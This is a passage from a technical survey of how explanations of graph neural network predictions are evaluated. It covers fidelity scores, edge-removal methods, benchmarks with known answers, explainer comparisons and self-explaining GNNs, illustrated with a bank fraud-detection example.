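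The paper suggests that the score may have failed on the tree with grids because the GIN generalised poorly. But this GIN classified 97% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 94% for the GCN, for which the score worked. The GIN may instead have relied on something other than the complete grid, in which case the planted pattern was the wrong standard. Like other comparisons with planted patterns, the test measures plausibility.

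Small deletions, like leave-one-out, can also miss redundant edges. In the original three-transfer detector, where either a or b adds 4 points and c adds 2, ordinary Fid+ is 4 for {a, b} and 2 for {a, c}. With a deletion probability of 10%, a and b both disappear only 1% of the time, so {a, b} scores 0.04. Transfer c disappears 10% of the time, so {a, c} scores 0.2. The randomised score is therefore higher for {a, c}, although only deleting {a, b} ends the alert. The tester has to choose between keeping the graphs normal-looking and deleting enough edges to reveal redundant ones.

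### Fine-tuning with limited deletion

F-Fidelity combines the two approaches. The tester copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their parts removed at random. These deletions don't depend on any explainer, so an explainer's choices can't reveal the class during fine-tuning, and the same copy can be used to test every explainer. To compute Fid+, the tester deletes a random half of the explanation, but never more than 10% of the whole input, so that the deletions stay within the range used in fine-tuning.

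For an account with 400 transfers, the limit is 40. A 20-transfer explanation loses 10, and a 200-transfer explanation loses 40 instead of 100. Above 80 transfers, the limit works like the fixed budget of Azzolin and colleagues, so padding an explanation lowers its score, but this penalty doesn't apply to padding shorter explanations.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect. They added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations and checked whether each score ranked them in the correct order. In one difficult case with images, where −1 is again perfect, the results were 0.81 for ordinary Fid+, 0.99 for retraining on the explainer's deletions, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Ordinary Fid+ and retraining ranked noisy explanations above clean ones, while F-Fidelity recovered most of the correct order.

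On text, ordinary Fid+ already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Blanking out 10% of the words lowered one text model's accuracy only from 82.5% to 79.8%, while blanking out 10% of the pixels lowered an image model's from 73.2% to 41.8%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy under random deletion first. If deleting random transfers barely lowers a detector's accuracy, ordinary Fid+ may be good enough.

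### A retrained model is a different model

The main objection to both fine-tuning methods is that they test a different model from the one that produced the alert. In the variant of the three-transfer detector, a and b trigger the alert only together. Suppose a tester fine-tunes this variant on accounts with random transfers missing but with the labels unchanged. Some fraudulent accounts now contain only a or only b, and the model can classify them correctly by learning that either one is enough, as in the original three-transfer detector. Deleting a then has no effect on the fine-tuned model, so a appears unnecessary in the test, although deleting it from the real record would end the original alert.

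Fine-tuning changed the models in the experiments. After fine-tuning with random deletions of up to 10%, one time-series model's accuracy on complete inputs fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, while another's rose from 82.2% to 86.4%. Zheng and colleagues also found that the more they deleted during fine-tuning, the less an image model agreed with its original version. Some disagreement on damaged images is intended, because the original model handles them badly, but the score does not distinguish this improvement from a change in what the model relies on.

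A GInX score is therefore best understood as a measure of the information about the correct class that the removed edges held and the remaining edges cannot supply. The score is useful for studying a dataset, but it doesn't show why a particular detector flagged a particular account.

One way to avoid the objection is to fine-tune the model before deployment. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a language model on text with hidden words, so that the deployed model can also handle the test inputs. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. A bank could similarly train its detector on accounts with missing transfers, then test the detector it deploys. That detector might still rely on different transfers than it would have without this training, but the explanation and the test would at least concern the same model.

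### Two meanings of removal

The second problem arises even when every reduced graph looks normal. Suppose a node receives messages of 3, 3 and 6 from neighbours a, b and c, and its layer averages them, so each message has a coefficient of 1/3 and the result is 4. A tester then removes the arcs from a and b to the node.

Structural deletion removes the two arcs from the graph and recomputes the average. The node has one neighbour left, so the message from c gets a coefficient of 1 and the result is 6. Message suppression keeps the arcs but sets their messages to zero. The node still has three neighbours, so the message from c keeps its coefficient of 1/3 and the result is 2. The two arcs therefore seem to lower the result under structural deletion and to raise it under message suppression.

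Di Mauro and colleagues show that, when a layer adds up weighted messages, the difference between the two results comes entirely from the surviving arcs. In the first layer it is

Σ (new coefficient − old coefficient) · message

where the sum runs over the arcs that remain. Here it is (1 − 1/3) · 6 = 4. The removed arcs contribute nothing either way.

They prove that the two operations always give the same output if the prediction depends only on the final numbers of the nodes and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average, which divides by the number of messages. Second, removing an arc must not change the coefficients of the others. In the proof, both versions start with the same node features, so the surviving messages are the same. The second condition keeps their coefficients the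 same, and the first means the silenced messages have no effect. The nodes therefore get the same new numbers, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

A GIN meets both conditions. A GCN fails the second because its coefficients depend on node degrees. GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, also fails the second because its attention weights at each node must sum to 1. Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible removal on a small graph with untrained models and recorded the largest difference in the logit.

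| Layer | Ignores zero messages | Coefficients stay fixed | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, average | no | yes | 0.410 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then averages the results fails both conditions, but the multiplication cancels the division in the average, leaving a plain sum.

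### What an edge weight of zero does

Software often removes an edge by setting its weight to zero, which can amount to either operation. *COMBINEX* (2025), which introduces a counterfactual explainer, states a theorem that a zero weight is equivalent to removing the edge in a layer that divides by node degree. The proof shows that the neighbour's features drop out in both cases but does not address the coefficients of the remaining edges. In the example with three neighbours, the theorem holds if the software computes degree by summing the edge weights. If it counts the edges instead, a zero weight only suppresses the message.

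Setting an edge's weight to zero may not remove the information it carries. *GInX-Eval* compares deleting edges with "soft" removal, which sets their weights to zero. In one of the layer types it uses, the model transforms the weight and adds it to the neighbour's features, so a weight of zero leaves those features in the message. After fine-tuning, soft removal lowered accuracy by a few hundredths or less, while deletion lowered it by tenths. The small effect of soft removal doesn't show that the edges were unimportant, because the model could still use much of the information they carried.

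### A crossed experiment

An explainer also removes or weakens edges while it builds its ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking scores better when the evaluator uses the same operation as the explainer.

Both rankings use integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as edge weights rise from 0 to 1. For the structural ranking, the weights act before the model computes degrees or attention. For the message ranking, they act on the finished messages. Each ranking was put through both tests, which removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the arcs. The tests measured the area under the curve of the drop in the logit for the class the model had predicted on the intact graph.

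The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, in 22 combinations with GIN, GCN and GATv2 models. For each combination, the researchers trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

The nine combinations with a GIN served as a control, since theory predicts no difference between the two tests for a GIN. The largest difference in the logit was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. Two other combinations were excluded because their models predicted the same class for nearly every molecule, which left eight with a GCN and three with GATv2.

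The table shows how much the areas of the structural and message rankings differed in each test. A positive number means that the structural ranking had the larger area when the evaluator deleted arcs ("deletion"), or that the message ranking did when the evaluator silenced messages ("suppression"). IG stands for integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Model | IG, deletion | IG, suppression | GNNExplainer, deletion | GNNExplainer, suppression |
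|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
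| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With integrated gradients, each ranking did better than the other under its own kind of removal in nine of the 11 combinations. The sum of the two differences, which Di Mauro and colleagues call the interaction, was positive in those nine and in Synth-Dist, where the message ranking did slightly better even under structural deletion but had a much larger advantage under suppression.

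BA-2Motifs was the exception, with an average interaction of −0.26 (95% interval −0.56 to 0.06). Its interaction fell from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four. The interaction was positive in nine combinations when measured on the margin and in ten when measured on the probability. Ten were also positive on the logit, but not the same ten.

A ranking built to predict the effect of one way of removing edges usually predicts it better than a ranking built for another. A benchmark that removes edges in only one way can therefore favour some explainers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their explanations.

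### The weaker result for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer's mask can also act before or after normalisation. The PyTorch Geometric version applies it to the finished messages, so evaluating that version by deleting edges mixes the two operations. Di Mauro and colleagues first held GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and compared the deletion and suppression tests. Measured on the logit, the scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, with suppression giving the larger area in five and deletion in two.

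When they also built rankings with a structural mask, each kind of mask did better under the matching kind of removal in only four combinations. In five, the structural mask did better even when the evaluator suppressed messages. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better under the removal that matched the other mask. Matching the mask to the removal method therefore doesn't reliably help GNNExplainer.

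These rankings were also unstable. Running GNNExplainer again on the same graph often produced a ranking only weakly correlated with the first, and training for up to 1,600 rounds did not fix this. Nerini and colleagues measured a stability of 0.96, but they compared edge weights in node classification, not rankings. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory because it describes particular runs, not a fixed property of the two masks.

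### Single arcs and pairs

In the main experiment, the evaluator removed arcs one at a time. In an undirected graph, where each edge consists of two arcs, this can remove one direction of an edge and leave the other. For example, after the arc from a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom is removed, messages can still pass from the nitrogen atom to the carbon atom. In reality, a chemical bond or a bank transfer can't be removed for only one of the two atoms or accounts it connects.

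The alternative is to add the two arcs' scores and remove the arcs together. With pairs, the interaction was positive in all 11 combinations, and each ranking did better under its own removal in every one. The interaction for BA-2Motifs changed from an uncertain −0.26 to a clear 0.33, so this exception in the main results depended on treating the arcs separately. The comparison between arcs and pairs is descriptive and involves two different tests, so it doesn't show that the pair result is more accurate than the arc result.

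### Limits of the experiment

All nine datasets involve classifying whole graphs, so the experiment doesn't show how often the effect occurs when a model scores single accounts. The three GATv2 combinations all use molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from that of chemistry. Di Mauro and colleagues disclose that they extended the set of combinations and made the logit their main output after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the final results.

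A larger area shows only that the output reacts strongly to one kind of removal, not that the explanation is better. Structural deletion can create unfamiliar inputs, such as impossible molecules. Message suppression leaves the graph intact but can produce internal values that never occurred in training. In an attention layer, for example, suppressing the message from a neighbour with a weight of 0.67 leaves weights that add up to 0.33 instead of 1.

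### Which removal fits which question

Structural deletion suits questions about how a change to the record would affect an alert. If a customer proves that a transfer never happened, the bank should delete it in both directions, recompute everything that depends on it and check whether the alert remains. Suppression would still count the transfer in the account's degree, which could affect the score.

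Message suppression suits questions about the flow of information, such as which transfers supplied the evidence behind a score. Suppose a layer averages one suspicious message of 10 and four ordinary messages of 0, which gives 2. Suppressing an ordinary message leaves the average at 2, because that message was already 0. Deleting the transfer raises the average to 2.5, because the layer now averages four messages instead of five. Schlichtkrull and colleagues similarly observe that many edges may be superfluous for everything except normalisation. An investigator who suspects that someone added harmless transfers to hide a fraudulent one needs structural deletion, since suppression would give the harmless transfers a score of zero.

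When researchers compare explainers and their question doesn't determine which test to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both, though one is enough for a GIN that sums its messages. They also ask researchers to report the kind of removal, the output, the target class and whether the test removes single arcs or pairs.

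## Tests on models whose reasoning is known, and comparisons of explainers

Scores for sufficiency and necessity depend on how the tester changes the graph. Checking whether an explainer recovers a planted pattern avoids this problem. But this measures faithfulness only if the GNN learned to use the pattern, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

### Planted patterns and shortcuts

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned early against this kind of evaluation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) listed the way researchers generate synthetic data as one of three common sources of error.

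In the dataset BA-2Motifs, graphs in one class contain a house-shaped pattern, and those in the other contain a five-node cycle. A house is itself a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so that edge is enough to tell the classes apart, even though the annotation marks the whole house. The extra edge also raises the average number of neighbours per node from 2 to 2.08 in every graph with a house. A model could therefore classify every graph correctly just by counting its edges.

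Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a model that seems to have done this. They trained three kinds of graph model on four synthetic datasets, and every model classified every graph correctly. On three of the datasets, the average number of neighbours alone separates the classes, so they compared the explanations with two possible answers, the nodes of the planted pattern and the nodes with more than three neighbours. The table gives AUROC values for class activation mapping (CAM), which splits the logit into one contribution per node. The echo state network is a graph model whose message-passing weights stay at their initial values.

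| Dataset | Echo state network, pattern | Echo state network, many neighbours | GIN, pattern | GIN, many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or no grid | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Grid and house, or only one | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

CAM looks mediocre on the echo state network when judged by the planted patterns, although it may have described that model's rule perfectly. But this conclusion assumes that the explainer is right. Integrated gradients also matched the many-neighbours answer perfectly for the GIN on every dataset except BA-2Motifs, which would suggest that the GIN used the shortcut too. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda instead attribute the match to how gradients behave when node features carry no information. Explanations alone can't establish what a trained model learned if the explainers' accuracy is in doubt.

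### A graph model built by hand

Researchers can know a model's reasoning from the start if they write its weights by hand. Monti, Bajardi and colleagues (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, did this for node features. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, extended the idea to edges.

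Their GNN imitates label propagation, a method in which each node repeatedly takes the majority label of its neighbours. If some accounts start with the label "fraud" or "normal", the first layer subtracts each account's number of normal neighbours from its number of fraudulent ones. A positive result labels the account fraudulent, a negative one labels it normal, and a tie leaves it without a label. The second layer repeats the count with the new labels. Each labelled neighbour counts as one vote, however large its own majority was. The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is fraud votes minus normal votes, so a lead of 2 gives 88%.

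They define the correct explanation using irreducible sets of edges. Deleting such a set changes the model's decision, but deleting any smaller part of it doesn't. A tie counts as a change. An edge is important if it belongs to at least one irreducible set. For a two-layer model, they prove that the important edges include every edge on a path that carries support for the predicted class to the target node.

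For example, suppose account T has three neighbours, P, Q and R. The first layer labels P and Q fraudulent and R normal, so the model classifies T as fraudulent by two votes to one. The edges from P and Q to T are important, and so are the edges from originally fraudulent accounts to P and Q. If R has two normal neighbours and one fraudulent neighbour, the edge from the fraudulent one is unimportant, because it was outvoted at R and deleting it leaves R's vote unchanged.

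### The definition applied to the three transfers

In the original three-transfer detector, the only irreducible set is {a, b}, so transfers a and b are important and c is not, although c adds 2 points to the score. In the variant, {a} and {b} are separate irreducible sets, so again only a and b are important. The definition identifies the right transfers for both alerts, but an investigator can't tell from the list whether they are interchangeable or needed together.

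An explainer passes this test if it ranks a and b above c. Leave-one-out, plain gradients and GOAt fail on the original detector because they rank c first. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values of the score also fail because they give all three transfers the same value. The Shapley values of the alert pass because they are ½ for a and b and 0 for c.

Taking all irreducible sets together also avoids an arbitrary choice between equally good answers. In the earlier example where an alert needs ten of twenty similar transfers, all twenty count as important.

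A weakness of the formal requirement is that it compares the absolute values of the attributions. An explainer that correctly gives a salary payment a large negative value could fail the requirement, since a payment that lowers the score is not important under this definition.

### Why precision matters

Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson tested explainers on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, with about 5, 10 or 50 neighbours per node. They gave 80% of the nodes random labels and then rewired a third of the edges from labelled nodes so that they joined nodes with the same label. They also used three citation networks, Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv, where 80% of the papers started with their true subject. In each case, they explained the model's predictions for 100 nodes.

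Most edges within two hops of a node are unimportant, which makes AUROC misleading. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 edges are important and an explainer ranks them 11th to 20th. Each important edge ranks above 980 of the 990 unimportant edges, so the AUROC is 0.99, but an investigator who reads only the top ten sees none of the important edges.

The problem is visible in the precision, the share of selected edges that are important. The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the precision at every possible cut-off, is only about 0.33 in this example. A random ranking would get about 0.01, the share of all edges that are important. This baseline changes with the graph, so the same score on a sparse graph and a dense one doesn't represent the same skill.

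### Two recurring errors

The first error is that explainers often gave high scores to edges that could not affect the prediction, such as the one from the outvoted account to R. The repair follows the direction of the messages. If an explainer scores the edge from R to T as unimportant, the repair also lowers the scores of the edges leading into R. The cut-off between important and unimportant is 0 for methods with positive and negative scores, and 0.5 for GNNExplainer.

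The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, before and after this repair. Deconvolution is a variant of backpropagation that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the model.

| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
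| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |
| LRP | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |

Deconvolution gained most on OGBN-ArXiv, the densest and largest of the three networks. The standard deviation of its results across nodes there also fell, from 30.0 to 12.8. GNNExplainer gained little because it tended to mark the whole misleading path, including the edge from R to T, so the repair had no unimportant edge to start from.

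The repair can also spread an error. In the original three-transfer detector, a plain gradient assigns 0 to transfers a and b because each is redundant. If the bank applied the repair in a deeper model, it would also dismiss the payments that funded the senders of a and b.

The second error is numerical. On dense graphs, many LRP and Deconvolution scores were too close to zero for the computer to rank properly. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson traced this to the size of the model's weights. A likely reason is that the lead is converted into a probability, which barely changes when the lead is large. With a lead of 20 votes, the probability is almost exactly 1, and its slope is about 0.000000002. If the weights are a quarter as large, the lead shrinks to 5 and the slope rises to 0.0066, but the predicted class stays the same.

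After the first repair, scaling the weights down brought Deconvolution close to integrated gradients, and LRP improved similarly. Scaling every weight in a trained model could change its predictions, but explaining the logit instead of the probability should help about as much without changing the model.

### From the hand-built model to trained ones

A failure on the hand-built model is informative because it can't result from the model learning the wrong rule. If an explainer ranks an outvoted edge highly in such a simple model, we have little reason to trust it with similar edges in a complicated one.

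An explainer's success on the hand-built model is less likely to carry over to a trained model than its failure is. In the final vote, every supporting edge adds one vote to the lead, so its gradient is positive even when the majority is large. A trained detector may have a ceiling like the one in the three-transfer example, where the gradients of a and b are zero. The hand-built model also has no node features apart from the labels, while a fraud detector may rely on an account's age or country. A score of 100 on Cora therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients would find the important edges for a model trained on Cora.

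Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson also tried SubgraphX, which took much longer and gave worse results. They suggest this is because it selects nodes and then returns all the edges between them. This makes it poorly suited to a test of single edges, but it might still find useful groups of accounts.

### Eight explainers on ten tasks

The July 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, the source of the stability and deletion figures given earlier, uses trained models and no planted answers. It covers eight explainers and about two million explanations. There are ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets, and each task has 100 predictions to explain. The models are two-layer GCNs and GATs. The benchmark measures running time and three properties of the edge scores.

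Stability is the similarity between two runs on the same input. The tester scales each run's list of edge scores to length 1 and computes 1 minus half the distance between the two lists. A value of 1 means the lists are identical up to scale. For methods without negative scores, the lowest possible value is 0.29, which occurs when the two runs give weight to entirely different edges. A stability of 0.8 therefore shows weaker agreement than it would on a scale that started at 0.

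Effective compactness is the number of edges the tester must delete, in the explainer's order, before the prediction changes. If the output is a number, it must change by more than a set amount. A lower count is better, and counting stops at 100 because a person could hardly inspect a longer list.

Pertinence is the share of these deletion steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than a random order has, averaged over many random orders. It does not measure how much more the output fell.

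| Explainer | Pertinence, node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression | Effective compactness, node classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 38.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 39.6 |
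| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 61.4 |

The first six methods all have a stability of 1.00, but LRP and saliency have much lower pertinence than the other four. Stability shows only that a method involves no randomness. An explainer that always listed an account's transfers by date would also score 1.00, without using the model.

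Saliency's pertinence is probably low because the method ignores the gradient's sign. Saliency usually means the gradient's absolute value, while gradient times input equals the plain gradient for unweighted edges. Ranking by absolute value mixes edges that raise the output with edges that lower it, and deleting both kinds together partly cancels the effect. In node regression, gradient times input scores 1.00 and saliency scores 0.57.

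Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input for most tasks because it nearly matches integrated gradients and is about a hundred times faster, taking at most 0.03 seconds. The small differences among the top four methods mean little in edge classification, where the standard deviations are around 0.25.

None of the methods produces a short list of edges in node classification. Even with the best one, changing the prediction took 37 deletions on average, while CF-GNNExplainer needed about two on its synthetic graphs when it succeeded. The datasets differ, and some predictions here may not depend on edges at all, but ranking edges individually is also a poor way to find a small set that together changes the prediction.

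### Below 0.5 without being worse than random

A random order should have a pertinence of 0.5. But ties count as failures, as Nerini and colleagues acknowledge, so an explanation can score below 0.5 without being worse than random. This effect can be large, as the three-transfer detector shows.

Suppose an explainer ranks the transfers a, b, c. The first deletion leaves the score at 6, which never beats a random order. The second lowers the score to 2 and ends the alert, so the test stops there. After two deletions, two-thirds of random orders still have a score of 4, so the pertinence is (0 + ⅔)/2, or 0.33. The ranking c, a, b gets 0.22, and a, c, b gets 0. Across all six possible rankings, pertinence averages only 0.19 and never exceeds 0.33.

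Yet the benchmark's guidelines advise rejecting explanations with pertinence below 0.5 and recommend a minimum of 0.6. A bank with many redundant transfers in its data could therefore reject a good explainer. It would be safer to compare each explainer's pertinence with that of random rankings on the same accounts.

The benchmark appears to have optimised GraphMask separately for each prediction, because GraphMask took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation and gave different results on repeated runs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had found that this version misses far more relevant edges than the version trained across graphs, so GraphMask's low scores are weak evidence against the trained version.

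The benchmark also excludes several methods discussed earlier, including PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, because it covers only explainers that can score both edges and features, handle all four types of task and have an open-source licence. None of its eight explainers is a Shapley method.

### Molecules with known chemical rules

The gradient methods' lead largely disappears in a benchmark where the correct explanation comes from chemistry. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) contains 50,000 real molecules labelled by seven rules, such as whether a molecule contains a boron atom or has more than four rings. Each rule also determines which atoms and bonds should appear in the explanation. Four of the rules have relevant bonds, and the other three concern single atoms.

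When a molecule contains the relevant structure, the benchmark measures AUROC. When the structure is absent, no part should stand out, so an explanation passes if none of its scores is an outlier. The table shows the results for bonds with a GIN.

| Explainer | AUROC when the structure is present | Share without outliers when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.33 |
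| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GraphMask | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| PGExplainer | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The best AUROC was only 0.65, although the GIN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 93% on every task. Proszewska and colleagues see this as a serious failure of the explainers and suggest that message passing spreads information to neighbouring atoms, which makes its source hard to locate. They acknowledge that the GIN may not have learned the intended rules, in which case a faithful explanation would score badly too.

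Some of their own results support this second reading. In the task of detecting structures that cause false alarms in drug screening, more accurate models tended to have explanations closer to the chemical rule. If the errors came only from the explainers, the choice of model should matter less.

The test for absent structures has a similar limitation. A model may treat certain atoms as evidence that a structure is absent, and a faithful explanation would then highlight those atoms. GNNExplainer's good result on this test may partly reflect its tendency to give edges similar weights, which also produces its near-random AUROC when the structure is present.

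### Benchmarks built automatically

Chemists have written down suitable rules for only a few datasets. In *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) generate the answers automatically, using the colouring procedure behind the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. Each atom starts with a colour for its element. In every round, it gets a new colour that depends on the colours of its neighbours, so after three rounds its colour describes its surroundings up to three bonds away.

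The method looks for a colour that is much more common in one class of molecules than in the other. It then discards molecules until the colour occurs in every molecule of one class and in none of the other. The correct explanation consists of the atoms with this colour and their surroundings. Some datasets have such a colour for each class. The first collection contains 15 datasets, and the published code can generate more than 2,000 others.

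A GIN can detect every pattern found this way, since it can distinguish whatever the colouring distinguishes. But it doesn't have to use the pattern, because the remaining molecules keep their original labels, and whatever else separated the two classes may still separate them.

Fontanesi and colleagues tested CAM, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and saliency as methods for scoring atoms. CAM came first on 13 of the 15 datasets. On one dataset, CAM scored a perfect 1.00 and saliency scored 0.02, so saliency ranked the atoms almost exactly backwards. But CAM doesn't score edges, so its success doesn't help an investigator who needs a list of transfers.

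In the same experiment, the overall ranking became statistically significant at the 1% level only with at least seven datasets, more than many explainer papers use. Even with all 15, the follow-up test found no significant difference between integrated gradients and random scores. This probably reflects a lack of statistical power, because integrated gradients beat random scores on all ten datasets with a pattern in only one class.

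### Why the rankings differ

The same explainer can do well in one study and badly in another. The columns below use different scores, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Explainer | Label propagation on OGBN-ArXiv, before repairs | Trained models, node classification | Bonds in molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.98 | 0.75 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
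| Deconvolution | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Saliency | – | 0.68 | 0.61 |

GNNExplainer's fall from 0.95 to 0.54 makes sense if its masks mostly record the signs of gradients. In the label-propagation model, an edge is important if it supports the predicted class, so the sign is nearly enough to identify important edges. Pertinence also depends on the size of each edge's effect. Training settings may also contribute, since Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson trained each mask for 10,000 rounds after noticing that longer training improved the results.

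Saliency performs better than gradient times input on molecules but worse on pertinence. Saliency discards the sign, which matters less on molecules because a chemical rule marks the bonds of a ring whether they raise or lower the model's output. In a deletion test, the sign determines whether removing an edge moves the output in the desired direction.

The type of task also matters. Sign changes make edge gradients unreliable on graph-level tasks. This could explain why gradient methods do well in the 2026 benchmark, which has no graph-level tasks, but poorly on molecules. It may also help explain why integrated gradients did worse than random deletion in *GInX-Eval*, although that test retrains the model.

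A bank therefore can't choose an explainer from a published comparison alone. Nerini and colleagues expect stability to carry over to new data, but advise measuring pertinence and compactness again on the user's own graphs. They recommend using 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment and at least 200 before deployment.

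## Graph models that select their own explanation

The explainers described so far start from a trained model and estimate which edges it used. A self-explaining GNN selects edges before it predicts. It has two parts, which developers train together. An extractor e reads the whole graph G and picks a subgraph, and a classifier g makes the prediction from that subgraph:

f(G) = g(e(G))

For an account with 400 transfers, the extractor might pick 5. The classifier would then compute the risk score from those 5, which also serve as the explanation.

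The extractor is usually a GNN that gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, much as PGExplainer does. A threshold or a top-k rule then turns the scores into a subgraph.

### How training limits the selection

A model trained only for accuracy could select every edge. SMGNN, a model from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, therefore adds size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer leaves the model fixed, whereas SMGNN's classifier adapts to the selection during training.

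Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, object to penalising size, because relevant patterns vary in size. The chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms. Their model, GSAT, limits information instead. It treats each score p as the probability of keeping the edge, and drops edges at random during training. The penalty for each edge is

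p · log(p / r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − r))

where r is a default probability, usually 0.7. The penalty is 0 at p = 0.7 and 0.36 at p = 1, so training raises an edge to 1 only if the classifier needs to receive it every time. The explanation consists of the edges with p close to 1. The other edges don't disappear. An edge at the default still reaches the classifier in 70% of the training draws, though the randomness limits how much information it can carry.

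*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 40%. At 40%, an account with 400 transfers always gets an explanation of 160 transfers. DIR is mainly designed to avoid shortcuts. For example, if most graphs with a house-shaped pattern also contain a tree, a model can reach high accuracy by recognising the tree instead of the house. During training, DIR combines each selection with leftover parts of other graphs, and penalises both the average loss and how much the loss varies between leftovers. This favours selections that predict the label whatever surrounds them. The trained model predicts from the selected part alone.

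### The case for selecting first

A self-explaining GNN selects edges as part of its computation, so there is no need to estimate afterwards which edges its classifier received. Because the classifier trains on fragments throughout, it also avoids a problem with masks fitted after training, which require a model trained on full graphs to classify small fragments.

Miao and colleagues show a problem with fitting an explainer to a model that is already trained. On molecules that may cause mutations, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 rounds of training, while their loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations worse, and without annotated answers a user wouldn't know when to stop. GSAT recovered the annotated chemical groups with an AUROC of 0.996, while GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask scored 0.61 to 0.62. GSAT also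 classified about as accurately as an ordinary GIN, with 96.2% correct compared with 95.7% on handwritten digits converted to graphs.

This comparison, like others that use annotated answers, measures plausibility, and the methods it compared explained different models. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness directly in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the models and the measures.

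### Running the model on its own explanation

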